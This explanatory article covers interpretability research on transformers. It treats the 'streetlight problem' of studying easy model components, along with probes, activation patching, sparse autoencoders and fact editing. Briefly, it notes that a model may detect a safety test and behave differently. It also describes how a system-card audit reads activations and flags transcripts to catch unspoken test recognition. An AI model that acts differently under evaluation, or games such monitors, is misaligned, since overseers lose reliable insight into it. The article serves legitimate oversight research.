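# The streetlight problem in choosing which model components to interpret

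## What are the parts of a language model, and what is the streetlight problem?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained model turns its input into its output. Engineers choose a language model's structure and training procedure, but training sets its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the model does. These numbers come without labels. Much of the interest in interpreting them comes from AI safety, because testing a model from the outside has limits. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that two models can give identical answers through quite different computations, and that a model may detect a safety test and behave differently during it.

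Some parts of a model are much easier to study than others. The streetlight problem is the worry that researchers focus on the easy parts while the computation that matters for safety, such as deception or planning, happens elsewhere. Judging that worry requires some knowledge of the parts and how they fit together.

### One token's path through a transformer

Almost every large language model is a transformer, a kind of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, with higher scores for tokens that are more likely to come next. For the prompt "Rome is in", the model predicts the next token at the last position, where the vector starts out representing "in". The question is how the model changes that vector so that "Italy" gets a high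 score. The sizes below are for GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that interpretability researchers have often studied.

The model first looks up the token "in" in a table that holds a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding, for each of about 50,000 tokens. GPT-2 then adds a second list that encodes the token's position, and nothing in the sum refers to Rome.

The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer updates. GPT-2 small has twelve layers, each with an attention part followed by an MLP part. Each part computes something from the current vector and adds the result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. Whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers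 unless a later component cancels it by adding the negative.

The vector at "in" has to pick up something about Rome, and attention heads are the only components that can bring it there. An attention head copies information from earlier token positions to the current one, and it has two parts. The QK circuit (for query and key) compares the vector at the current position with the vector at every position so far, its own included, and turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one. These weights are the attention pattern. The OV circuit (for output and value) is a fixed matrix that determines what the head extracts from a position and adds to the stream. With $x_i$ for the vector at position $i$, and 64 for the width of a head:

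$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^\top}{\sqrt{64}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

If a head gives "Rome" a weight of 0.9 and the other two tokens 0.05 each, its output consists mostly of whatever the OV circuit extracts at "Rome". That might be the fact that Rome is an Italian city, or only that the word is a name, and the attention pattern would be the same either way. The separation also lets Elhage and colleagues record the attention patterns on a first run and hold them fixed on a second, which makes a model built only from attention heads a linear function of its input tokens. This simplification leaves the patterns themselves unexplained.

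Next comes the MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron), which processes one token position at a time and consists of 3,072 neurons. Each neuron multiplies the 768 numbers in the stream by its own input weights, sums them, passes the total through a curve $g$ that flattens most negative values to nearly zero, and adds its own output vector to the stream in proportion to the result:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_{u=1}^{3072} g(x \cdot w^{\text{in}}_u)\; w^{\text{out}}_u$$

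*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) compares this to looking something up in a memory. A neuron's input weights are the pattern to match, and its output vector is the content stored under that pattern. Once a head has brought information about Rome to the last position, a neuron that responds to Italian cities could add a vector that favours "Italy". Researchers can follow information through a chain of OV circuits by multiplying the matrices together and examining the product, but they cannot do the same through a neuron, because the curve it applies is not a matrix multiplication.

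After the twelfth layer, the model multiplies the final vector at "in" by the unembedding matrix, which has one column of weights per vocabulary token. This gives each token a score, or logit, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. Because the final vector is a sum, each score is also a sum. In GPT-2 small, the score for "Italy" splits into 157 terms: one for each of the 144 heads, one for each of the 12 MLP layers, and one for the embedding. The split leaves out bias terms and treats layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each part reads the stream, as constant. With these simplifications, a single run of the model is enough to rank the components by their direct contribution to an answer.

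Such a ranking misses components that work only through others. Elhage and colleagues found a clear case in small models with two layers of attention heads and no MLP layers. When a text contains a token A followed by B, and A appears again later, these models predict B. An early head writes information about the previous token into each position. At the second A, a later head, which they call an induction head, attends to the position marked as following an A and copies the B there. The early head adds nothing directly to the score for B, but the mechanism fails without it.

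### Features and superposition

To interpret a model's activations (the vectors it computes from an input, as opposed to its fixed weights), researchers usually assume that a concept corresponds to a feature, which is a direction in those activations. The dot product of an activation with that direction then measures how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues regard this assumption as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples in which a model represents something along a curved surface or across several interacting subspaces.

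In practice, most MLP neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things rather than to one feature. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions. There is still some reason to expect a single MLP neuron to stand for one feature, because the curve acts on each neuron separately. The residual stream has no such step. One could rotate its 768 coordinates and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's behaviour, so there is no particular reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything.

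For example, a model can represent three features in an activation of only two numbers by giving them the directions A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87), which point 120 degrees apart. When only A is present, the activation is (1, 0), and its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting negative values to zero leaves 1, 0 and 0, which correctly shows that only A is present. When A and B are both present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each feature registers at half its true strength. When all three are present, the vectors cancel to (0, 0) and none of the features can be detected. The scheme therefore works well only if the features seldom occur together, and Ferrando and colleagues report that in experiments on toy models, superposition did appear when the features were rare in the training data. The first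 number in the activation is 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C, so anyone who studied it alone would find a unit that reacts to three different things.

Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.04, compared with 0.5 in the example, so a residual stream of that width could hold thousands of features with modest interference, provided that few are active at once. The stream is also under pressure to hold many features, because all of GPT-2 small's neurons communicate through it and there are 48 of them for every dimension. Elhage and colleagues therefore expected such bottlenecks to be unusually hard to interpret.

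Superposition remains a hypothesis about large models. Barez and colleagues note that a neuron can respond to several things even when features do not outnumber neurons, so finding such neurons does not prove superposition.

### The basic tools

A site is a place where a method reads or changes a model. It can be a component or the residual stream, at a given layer and token position. Researchers mostly use five tools.

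A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one concept from activations. To look for sentiment, for example, a researcher collects activations at one site for many positive and negative sentences, fits a boundary between the two groups, and tests it on sentences not used in the fitting. High accuracy shows that the information is present at the site, but not that the model uses it.

A lens turns an activation from partway through a model's computation into a ranked list of words. The original version, the logit lens, multiplies the residual stream at a middle layer by the unembedding matrix, skipping the remaining layers. It gives implausible lists in some models, and later versions train a correction for each layer.

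Ablation means removing a component or direction to see how the output changes. The researcher replaces the component's activation with zeros, or with its average over many inputs. Zeros can put the model in a state that never arises in normal use. Later components also sometimes compensate for the missing one, so a small effect does not prove that the component was doing nothing.

Activation patching replaces an activation with the one from another input. A researcher runs the model on "Paris is in", saves the output of one MLP layer, and inserts it while the model processes "Rome is in". If the answer flips from "Italy" to "France", that layer's output carries information that distinguishes the two cities. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) reports that even when there is strong evidence that a model stores a concept in one part, researchers can sometimes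 change the model's knowledge of that concept by altering a different part.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a trained dictionary that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features, and so attempts to undo superposition. Training balances two penalties, one on the difference between the original activation and the rebuilt one, the other on the total strength of the features in use:

$$\text{loss} = \lVert z - \hat{z} \rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_k |h_k|$$

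Here $z$ is the activation, $\hat{z}$ is its reconstruction, and $h_k$ is the strength of feature $k$. The difference $z - \hat{z}$ is the reconstruction error. Transcoders and attribution graphs build on this idea. Transcoders imitate a whole MLP layer using similarly sparse features, and attribution graphs show how features influence one another on a single prompt.

### The size of the search

GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, and its internals already present a large search problem.

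| What one might examine | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights in a layer | 4 × 768 × 768 | 2,359,296 |
| MLP weights in a layer | 2 × 768 × 3,072 | 4,718,592 |
| Attention heads | 12 × 12 | 144 |
| Neurons | 12 × 3,072 | 36,864 |
| Pairs of heads in different layers | 66 × 12 × 12 | 9,504 |
| Routes through the heads | 13¹² | about 2.3 × 10¹³ |

The first two rows show that the MLP layers hold two thirds of the weights in each layer. Elhage and colleagues conclude that studying only the attention heads will leave much of a model's behaviour unexplained. They add that the problem is worse than this share suggests, because many heads take input from MLP layers or feed into them.

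Ablating every head in turn on one prompt takes 144 runs of the model, and ablating every neuron in turn takes 36,864. Both are feasible, but ablating every pair of neurons would take about 680 million runs. Testing components one at a time can miss a behaviour that depends on two components, because if either can substitute for the other, no single ablation will reveal the dependence.

The last row of the table gives the number of paths information can take from the embedding to the output. At each of the twelve layers, it can pass through one of the twelve heads or skip them all, so there are thirteen options per layer and 13¹² paths in total. For GPT-3, which has 96 layers of 96 heads, the same calculation gives a number with 191 digits. These counts leave out the MLP layers, which would add many more paths.

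Most of these routes probably do very little. When Elhage and colleagues measured how much the routes through two successive heads improved predictions in a two-layer model, the effect was small, though they suspected that such chains matter more in larger models. The number of routes therefore shows how many possibilities a researcher would have to rule out, but not how many the model uses. Even a single route can contain a lot of information. The OV circuit of one head, written out as a table from input tokens to output tokens, has about 2.5 billion entries.

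Barez and colleagues describe newer models in which several heads share part of their QK and OV machinery, and others in which a set of alternative "experts" replaces each MLP layer. A token still follows the same general path through these models.

### The streetlight problem as three claims

A language model has so many parts that researchers have to choose which ones to study, and an old joke illustrates one way of choosing badly. A policeman finds a drunk man looking for his keys under a streetlight. The man says he dropped them in the park. When the policeman asks why he isn't looking there, the man replies that the light is better here.

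The philosopher Abraham Kaplan brought the joke into the methodology of the social sciences in 1964 as the principle of the drunkard's search. The joke is not always a criticism, and Noam Chomsky has used it as a fair description of science in general, since scientists can only look where they are able to see. In interpretability, Bereska and Gavves's review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) credits the term "streetlight interpretability" to the researcher Stephen Casper, writing in 2023, and discusses it together with cherry-picking, which means showing only the examples that came out well. The complaint can apply to easy tasks and small models as much as to easy components. For components and other sites, it consists of three claims: researchers put more effort into the sites that are easier to study; most of the computation that matters for safety happens elsewhere; and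 findings at the easy sites do not carry over to the hard ones.

The worry is serious only if all three are true. If researchers favour tractable sites, those with working methods of study that need few resources, but deception and planning happen there too, then the preference does no harm. Starting with the easy sites is also sensible if deception happens at the hard ones but lessons from the easy sites apply there.

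We can test whether researchers favour components that are easy to study by comparing the amount of work on each kind of component with how hard it is to study and with its share of the model's computation. Elhage and colleagues, for example, left MLP layers out of the models they analysed, partly because they had had much less success in understanding them, and called the omission a major weakness. The fact that many researchers study one component is weaker evidence, since they may have chosen it because it matters.

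Ablation and activation patching can help researchers find out whether safety-relevant computation lies outside the components that are easiest to interpret. A researcher can remove or swap an activation without knowing what it means, and so can learn that a part of the model matters before anyone can explain it. However, testing components one at a time tends to find concentrated mechanisms and miss diffuse ones. Removing one attention head may have a large effect on a behaviour that depends on three heads, but removing one neuron will barely affect a behaviour that depends on three thousand.

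We can expect some findings to carry over because every component writes its results into the residual stream. A method that reads the stream can detect what an MLP layer produces even if nobody understands the layer, and that may be enough to raise an alarm. Some findings have also held in larger models. Elhage and colleagues saw the same kind of induction heads in large models that they had worked out in two-layer models. But that finding carried over from attention heads to other attention heads, and knowing how a head finds a repeated word does not explain how an MLP layer links Rome to Italy.

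## Which parts have researchers studied most, and why those?

The set of components that are easy to study has changed several times. In 2021 researchers could take attention heads apart with simple matrix arithmetic but had made little progress on MLP layers. By 2024 they had working methods for MLP layers and the residual stream, and some described attention as neglected.

### How the favoured sites changed

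Early work on neural networks often examined single neurons. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) connects this habit to the neuron doctrine, the idea that individual neurons are the basic units of the nervous system. Studying single neurons stopped looking promising once researchers found that many of them respond to several unrelated things.

After transformers appeared in 2017, attention seemed to offer a better view, because an attention pattern is a table of weights between words and is easy to plot. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes how these plots revealed heads that picked out acronyms or seemed to link pronouns to the people they referred to. But a pattern does not show what a head copies, and Sharkey and colleagues cite work from 2019 and 2020 suggesting that attention patterns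 can mislead.

Over the same years, many researchers trained probes on the output of whole layers. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) attributes the popularity of probes to the success of models such as BERT and GPT-2, which beat earlier systems for reasons nobody understood and were already too big for the older methods of studying one neuron at a time. According to the paper, causal methods spread more widely after 2020, when Jesse Vig and colleagues proposed scoring each neuron and attention head by its effect on the model's output.

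The attention-only models that Elhage and colleagues published in 2021 belong to this period. Researchers can read the behaviour of a one-layer attention-only model directly from its matrices, as rules of the form "if this token appeared earlier and that one is current, raise the score of a third". When a team at Anthropic tried to reproduce the tables of rules, it found that the results depended heavily on small details of training, as it reported in the July 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates*. In the best runs, on models with one to four layers, about 25% to 75% of the entries were interpretable rules of this kind. The team advised being suspicious of any table with less than about 10%.

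MLP layers remained hard to interpret even in tiny networks. Anthropic's January 2024 *Circuits Updates* describes an attempt to explain networks that recognise handwritten digits, with one to three layers of 16 to 64 neurons each. A network with no hidden layer is fairly easy to explain, because each pixel counts for or against each digit. The team knew of no explanation for how a network with one hidden layer works. Using dictionary learning, it found features that looked like templates for different ways of drawing a digit. But reconstructing the activations accurately took either about as many features as images in the dataset or many features active at once. The team could not tell whether it had found the network's own units or groups of similar images, and it eventually switched to language models.

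Researchers also became interested in MLP layers because several studies suggested that these layers store facts. In 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues changed individual facts in a model by editing MLP weights. In *From Concepts to Components*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025) attribute the prominence of neurons in later work on localisation, the search for the parts of a model on which a behaviour depends, to this view of MLP layers as memories. They add that this work mostly involved simple concepts, such as grammatical number or the fact that Paris is in France.

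In 2023, dictionary learning changed which parts researchers studied. Anthropic's team began with a one-layer model that had 512 neurons, then studied the MLP layers of an eight-layer model, and by January 2024 had extracted features from models with billions of parameters. Researchers then mostly moved from MLP layers to the residual stream. In January 2024, Anthropic had called the stream a less natural place to look because its individual coordinates have no special meaning. Yet the team's *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published that May, studied the stream at a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, partly because the stream is narrower than an MLP layer, so training a dictionary on it takes less compute.

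Chris Olah, the Anthropic co-founder who leads this research, reviewed the open problems in "The Next Five Hurdles", a note in the July 2024 issue. He wrote that a year earlier he would have ranked superposition as the most important, followed by the problem of getting from readable pieces to an understanding of a whole model. Attention superposition, the spreading of one attention behaviour over several heads, would have come third, as "a very tertiary challenge". After a year of progress on ordinary superposition, attention superposition had moved up his list. The list also included features too rare for a dictionary to find, features spread across layers, and interference weights, which are apparent connections between features that arise only because the features share dimensions.

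Olah also said that his group worked on ordinary superposition first because it had blocked the study of much else, whereas the remaining problems could be attacked in parallel. If he is right, the group earlier neglected attention at least partly because it made sense to do other work first. Other choices look more like attempts to avoid difficulty. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025), Olah, Turner and Conerly call interference weights a central obstacle to explaining a model in general. They say that avoiding these weights was the main reason for studying attribution graphs, which cover one prompt at a time.

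The group did return to attention in 2025. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues reported on several new methods in *Progress on Attention* and concluded that the core remaining problem was why heads attend where they do. In July, Olah restated the 2021 framework in terms of features in a note for Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. At Google DeepMind, by contrast, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team was turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI.

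This history relies heavily on published notes from one company's researchers, who are unusually frank about what they tried and abandoned. It is good evidence of how that group chose which parts of a model to study, but weaker evidence about the field as a whole.

### What current tools and audits cover

Nobody appears to have published a count of interpretability papers by the component they study. Sawant and Krejčí followed a standard protocol for mapping a field in their review. They recorded each source's model architecture, technique, model size and code availability, but not which component it studied.

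Researchers differ in which components they describe as neglected or difficult. Su and colleagues write that work on tracing behaviours to components mainly studies MLP neurons and tends to overlook attention. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, call attention patterns "often-overlooked", although their own survey of earlier work lists many studies of specialised heads. Sawant and Krejčí single out MLP layers as particularly challenging. These are opinions, and two of the three papers present a new method for the part they describe as neglected, which gives those researchers a reason to stress the gap. The remarks can all be true at once. For example, researchers may have named many heads by what they do without explaining how those heads choose where to attend.

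Training a dictionary takes a lot of computing power, so many researchers use ready-made ones from open collections. A site that these collections include takes much less computing power to study than one they leave out. Google DeepMind released two such collections, Gemma Scope in 2024 and Gemma Scope 2 in 2025, for successive generations of its open Gemma models. A group led by researchers at Fudan University released Llama Scope in 2024 for a Meta model.

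| Collection | Models | Layers | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters | All layers of the two smaller models, a few of the largest | Residual stream, MLP output, combined output of the attention heads |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters | All 32 | The same three, plus transcoders for the MLP layers |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters | All | The same three, plus transcoders |

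Llama Scope, for instance, contains 256 dictionaries, with four kinds for each of 32 layers, each in two sizes. The collections therefore cover the depth of these models well, including the MLP layers, which were the hard case in 2021. But they have no dictionaries for the QK circuit. Their attention dictionaries describe the combined output that a layer's heads added to the residual stream, not why a head attended to one word rather than another. As of January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues knew of no public attempt to apply dictionaries to every set of activations in a model.

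A collection shows what researchers can easily study, which is not quite the same as what they do study. But availability clearly affects some decisions. Su and colleagues wanted features that already had descriptions and knew of only one public set, so they ran that part of their work on the small Gemma model those features came from.

Audits of commercial models read fewer sites. In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview. The section on the model's internals lists five recurring methods:

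- a sparse autoencoder trained on one middle layer, about two thirds of the way through the model
- emotion vectors, which come from comparing activations on stories about characters who feel different emotions
- persona vectors, which come from comparing activations when the model plays different personalities
- steering, which adds a vector to the residual stream at every token position, sometimes at several layers
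- an activation verbaliser, a version of the model trained to describe the activation at a single token in ordinary language

None of the five examines an attention pattern, an individual head or an individual MLP neuron. Researchers can also look at very few token positions. The auditors looked for signs that the model recognised a test without saying so by applying the verbaliser to the colon just before the model's reply, where the model often stores information about what it is going to write. For monitoring during training, they instead took each feature's highest activation across the whole transcript and flagged the transcript if that value fell in the top 1% of a reference set.

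Other work reads activations from the same depth. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* describes a related method, the natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into text and then tries to rebuild the activation from the text. It reads layer 20 of 28 in one open model and layer 53 of 80 in another. A 2026 guide to current methods on the blog Astral Codex Ten suggests that the wider field also focuses on activations inside the model. Probes, sparse autoencoders, verbalisers and emotion vectors all start from them, and the guide calls probes a workhorse despite their simplicity.

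Researchers now favor activations over the mechanisms that produce them more than they favor heads over MLP layers. Sharkey and colleagues write that researchers in their field mainly try to understand activations and pay little attention to how the weights compute them. In the personal essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a Google DeepMind researcher similarly describes much recent work as extracting features from a model's representations.

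### What makes a site easy to study

The residual stream appeals to researchers partly because every component adds its output to the same vector, so a probe at one site can pick up a concept no matter which earlier component wrote it. Changing the stream is just as convenient, since every later layer reads a vector added there. But the sum doesn't show which component contributed what. Someone who finds "Italy" in the stream still has to find out whether a head copied it from earlier in the text or an MLP layer supplied it.

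Methods are also simpler when they can treat each token position separately. To train a dictionary on the residual stream, a researcher can collect activations from millions of texts, shuffle them and feed them in one at a time. Jermyn and colleagues could do the same for the outputs of attention layers. They preferred a richer method, the multi-token transcoder, because it shows which positions a head moves information from and to. But that method needs the whole context at once, and it uses the original model's attention patterns without explaining them.

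Attention patterns are hard to study with the standard tools. In a text of 256 tokens, one head has 32,896 attention weights, one for each pairing of a position with itself or an earlier one. A text twice as long has nearly four times as many. Katzy and colleagues point out that existing techniques find one-dimensional features, while a pattern is a two-dimensional grid, so they used methods from image recognition instead. Jermyn and colleagues had tried a more ambitious approach, training a wide layer of simple heads to imitate an ordinary attention layer. They found some interpretable heads, but they struggled to scale the method up and had no clear way to measure which of many design choices were better.

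Some activations also have the advantage of being easy to translate into words. Close to the output, a researcher can learn something about a feature by listing the words it makes more likely. In the eight-layer model, Anthropic found that features in the last layer often responded to single tokens and predicted plausible next ones. More abstract features, such as one for text with strong negative emotion, appeared earlier. The team's impression, which was not based on a careful count, was that layers four to six held the most high-level features. If this pattern is general, the layers that are easiest to read as words are not the ones with the most abstract content, which helps explain why a point two thirds of the way through the model is popular. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* describes activations there as deep enough to carry meaning but not yet reduced to a prediction of the next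 word.

The computing power needed to train dictionaries also limits how many sites researchers study. A dictionary usually has more parameters than the layer it describes. For GPT-2 small, a dictionary with 32 features for each of the residual stream's 768 dimensions would have 24,576 features. Each feature needs 768 weights to detect it and 768 to write it back, so the dictionary would have about 38 million weights, compared with 7.1 million in the layer. Covering three sites in each of the twelve layers would take about 1.4 billion weights, roughly eleven times as many as the model has. Running the model to collect activations would also take much of the computing power. An audit of a model thousands of times larger might therefore cover only one layer.

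The number of candidates also affects which components researchers study. Mueller and colleagues compare types of components by how many there are and how much each one explains. Even a slow method can test every layer, but a layer contains so much that knowing it matters explains little. Neurons and attention heads are more precise and still few enough to test one by one, especially heads. Researchers study groups of neurons much less often, because a layer with $n$ neurons has $2^n$ possible groups. Directions in the residual stream are unlimited in number, so researchers have to train a probe or a dictionary to find the interesting ones. Faster approximations make large numbers of components somewhat easier to test by estimating every component's effect from a fixed number of passes through the model, but they are less accurate.

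Shared software keeps researchers working on the models and components that were chosen early. TransformerLens, an open-source library that Neel Nanda originally developed, lets researchers save, change or remove the internal activations of models such as the GPT-2 family while the model runs. Sawant and Krejčí value it for quick experiments that need little computing power. A student who wants to test an idea quickly will naturally use a model the library supports and a site for which someone has already published a dictionary. The new results then give others a reason to use the same model and site.

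Small models and artificial tasks have a similar effect. A prompt such as "Rome is in" has one correct next word, so researchers can measure the effect of an intervention as a change in one score. They can run these experiments quickly and repeat them with thousands of cities. But Katzy and colleagues repeat a common criticism that the features and circuits researchers find often depend on narrowly designed inputs and may not appear in ordinary, messy text. For this reason, they drew their own test cases from a large collection of Java code. Interpretable tasks can also favour particular components. Repeated text suits the study of induction heads, and factual questions suit the study of MLP layers. Neither task is well suited to studying a behaviour that unfolds over several pages and has no single word as its answer.

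### Sites in newer models

In models with a set of experts in place of each MLP layer, known as mixture-of-experts models, each expert is a small MLP network, and a component called the router decides which of them process each token. The router multiplies the vector $x$ in the stream by a matrix $W_r$ to give every expert a score, and keeps the few experts with the highest scores. In a common version, with $E_e(x)$ for the output of expert $e$, the layer adds

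$$\sum_{e \,\in\, \text{top } k} p_e\, E_e(x), \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}(x W_r)$$

Routers have most of the properties that make a site easy to study. They work on one position at a time. Researchers can record their choices without training anything, and the records take very little storage because each choice is a short list of expert numbers. Researchers can also force a token through different experts and see what changes.

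However, the record of those choices has the same weakness as an attention pattern, because it shows which experts processed a token but not what they computed. The number of possible combinations is also large, at about 4.1 × 10¹⁴ per layer for a router that picks 8 of 256 experts. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that with enough experts and few active at once, each expert might have an understandable job. They also report that many attempts to build models with more readable activations have reduced performance and allowed superposition to return in another way. The models that Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope cover have no expert routers, so researchers can't use these collections as a starting point for this problem.

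### A precedent in neuroscience

Neuroscientists faced a similar problem with the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. By the early 2000s it was one of the most thoroughly studied parts of the brain, and textbooks described its cells with some confidence. In *How Close Are We to Understanding V1?* (2005), Bruno Olshausen and David Field estimated that about 85% of V1's function remained unexplained. To estimate the explained share, they multiplied the share of cells that the recordings represented by the share of those cells' activity that models could predict.

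One of Olshausen and Field's main reasons was biased sampling. The electrodes of the time picked up large cells more easily than small ones. Experimenters also often moved an electrode until they found a cell that responded clearly to their images, so they were likely to miss cells that fired rarely. Olshausen and Field were also concerned about the images, which were often simple bars and gratings chosen because they were easy to control.

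Interpretability researchers can record every neuron in a model on any text they like, so they do not have the electrode problem. They select later, when they decide what to explain. Dictionaries find common features more readily than rare ones, and Olah has compared them to a telescope that at first shows only the brightest stars. Researchers then choose among the features the dictionary finds. When Anthropic listed examples from its eight-layer model, it warned that it had been looking for features relevant to safety and that the list was "very much not a random sample". With complete access, researchers can instead choose components at random, try to explain each one, and report the failures along with the successes.

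## Does finding a concept at a site show that the model uses it there?

A claim that a model represents a concept at some site can rest on any of three findings. A probe may be able to recover the concept from the activation there. Changing that activation may change the model's answer. Or the site may be where the model computes the concept from other information. Researchers often infer one of these from another without separate evidence. This matters for the streetlight problem because the sites that are easiest to read and change may not be the ones where the computation happens.

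Suppose that, given the prompt "Rome is in", an early MLP layer at the position of "Rome" adds the fact that Rome is in Italy. A later attention head copies this to the last position, where it raises the score for "Italy". A probe on the residual stream at the last position will then find "Italy" in the upper layers, and changing the stream there will change the answer. Both results are correct, but the model retrieved the fact several layers earlier, at the position of "Rome". The same method might also recover the language of the prompt or the length of the city's name, even if the model uses neither to produce the answer.

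### What probes find in random networks

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time picked out parts of the brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The scan produced so many measurements that some matched the emotions by chance, and the analysis did not correct for this.

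Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, gave the language model BERT random weights, so that it had learned nothing, and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. They averaged the activations over each sentence and looked for signs of whether the review was positive. Several principal components, the directions along which the activations varied most, correlated with sentiment at the usual 5% significance level. A simple probe also predicted sentiment with nontrivial accuracy on sentences it had not been trained on.

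Chance can explain some of the correlations, since about one in twenty unrelated directions will pass a 5% test, but it doesn't explain the probe's success. Random weights transform the words of a sentence without erasing the differences between them, so a review containing "awful" still produces different activations from one containing "wonderful". The probe can learn that difference from its own training labels.

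Méloux and colleagues propose running the same method on a copy of the network with random weights and reporting only what exceeds the result there. For probes, this removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. They call it a very low bar, and neither passing nor failing it shows whether the model uses the concept. Training may make a concept easier for a probe to read even if the model never uses it. The model may also rely on something that a probe can read just as well in a random network, such as the presence of a particular word.

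Like probes, sparse autoencoders have produced plausible-looking results on random networks. So have searches for circuits (sets of connected components that together perform a task) and methods that match a model's activations to the steps of a proposed algorithm. Méloux and colleagues argue that these failures all occur because a model's activations seldom single out one explanation. If several incompatible explanations fit equally well, small choices in the method determine which one a researcher finds.

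### Activation patching step by step

Activation patching tests whether a site affects the output. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose two prompts with the same number of tokens that differ in one respect, such as "Paris is in" (the source) and "Rome is in" (the target).
2. Choose a measure of the answer, usually the gap between two output scores.
3. Run the model on the source prompt and save its activations.
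4. Run it on the target prompt, but replace the activation at one site with the saved one. Every later layer then computes its output from the altered input.
5. Work out how far the gap has moved from its value on the target towards its value on the source.
6. Repeat with other sites and many pairs of prompts.

If $d$ is the score for "Italy" minus the score for "France", the result of step 5 is

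$$\text{share moved} = \frac{d_{\text{target}} - d_{\text{patched}}}{d_{\text{target}} - d_{\text{source}}}$$

The scores below are made up, for a model with twelve layers.

| Run | "Italy" | "France" | Gap | Share moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Rome is in", unpatched | 14 | 10 | 4 | 0% |
| "Paris is in", unpatched | 9 | 15 | −6 | 100% |
| MLP layer 3 patched at the city's name | 11 | 14 | −3 | 70% |
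| One head in layer 9 patched at "in" | 11.5 | 12.5 | −1 | 50% |
| MLP layer 10 patched at "in" | 14.5 | 10 | 4.5 | −5% |
| Residual stream after layer 12 patched at "in" | 9 | 15 | −6 | 100% |

The MLP layer and the head account for 70% and 50%, which add up to more than 100%. Their contributions overlap because the head passes on some of what the MLP layer wrote. Patching finds every component in such a chain, including those that only carry information.

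The result also depends on the pair of prompts. Both prompts here call for a country, so a component that detects the need for a country has almost the same activation on each, and swapping that activation has almost no effect. Finding that component requires a source prompt such as "Rome fell in", which calls for a date.

To show that a component computes something, a researcher has to compare its input with its output. If a probe can recover "Italy" from the MLP layer's output but not from its input, the layer is a good candidate. But the result depends on the probe, because a sufficiently powerful one could learn that Rome is in Italy and recover "Italy" from an input that only encodes "Rome". Finding where a model computes a fact therefore means finding where the fact becomes available in a form that later components can use.

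### Facts that researchers can edit almost anywhere

In their 2022 work on fact editing, Meng, Bau and colleagues used effects at particular sites to support a claim about where facts are stored. They used a version of patching called causal tracing. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which ruins the answer. In one example, the probability of "Seattle" fell from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restored the original activations at one token position and a few neighbouring layers at a time. If restoring an activation brings the answer back, that activation carries information about the fact.

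On average, the effects for MLP layers were largest in the early and middle layers, at the last token of the subject. The group used this result to choose where to edit. Its method, ROME, makes a small change to the output matrix of one MLP layer so that the layer produces a new fact when it processes the subject. The method worked well, which seemed to confirm that the facts were in those layers.

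Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared tracing with editing on 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, could already complete correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect and tried an edit at each of nine layers. If tracing shows where to edit, edits should succeed most where the tracing effect is largest. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's usual choice, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

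Hase and colleagues tested ROME and other editing methods, with goals that included erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. Much of the variation was left to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. With ROME alone, tracing might have had little left to explain, because ROME achieved more than 96% of the largest possible improvement at every layer they tested except the last, so edits at the same layer hardly differed.

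They conclude that tracing shows which activations carry a fact, while editing shows where a change can override it. Overriding is easy in the residual stream because a strong enough addition at one layer can outweigh what several other layers have added. They suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They still credit tracing with showing that the subject's last token matters, and ROME does work better on average there than at other tokens. Their evidence comes from short factual prompts in English and two models that are now old and small.

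Steering has the same limitation. A researcher who makes a model more cautious by adding a vector to its residual stream has found a place where caution can be increased, but still does not know where it normally arises.
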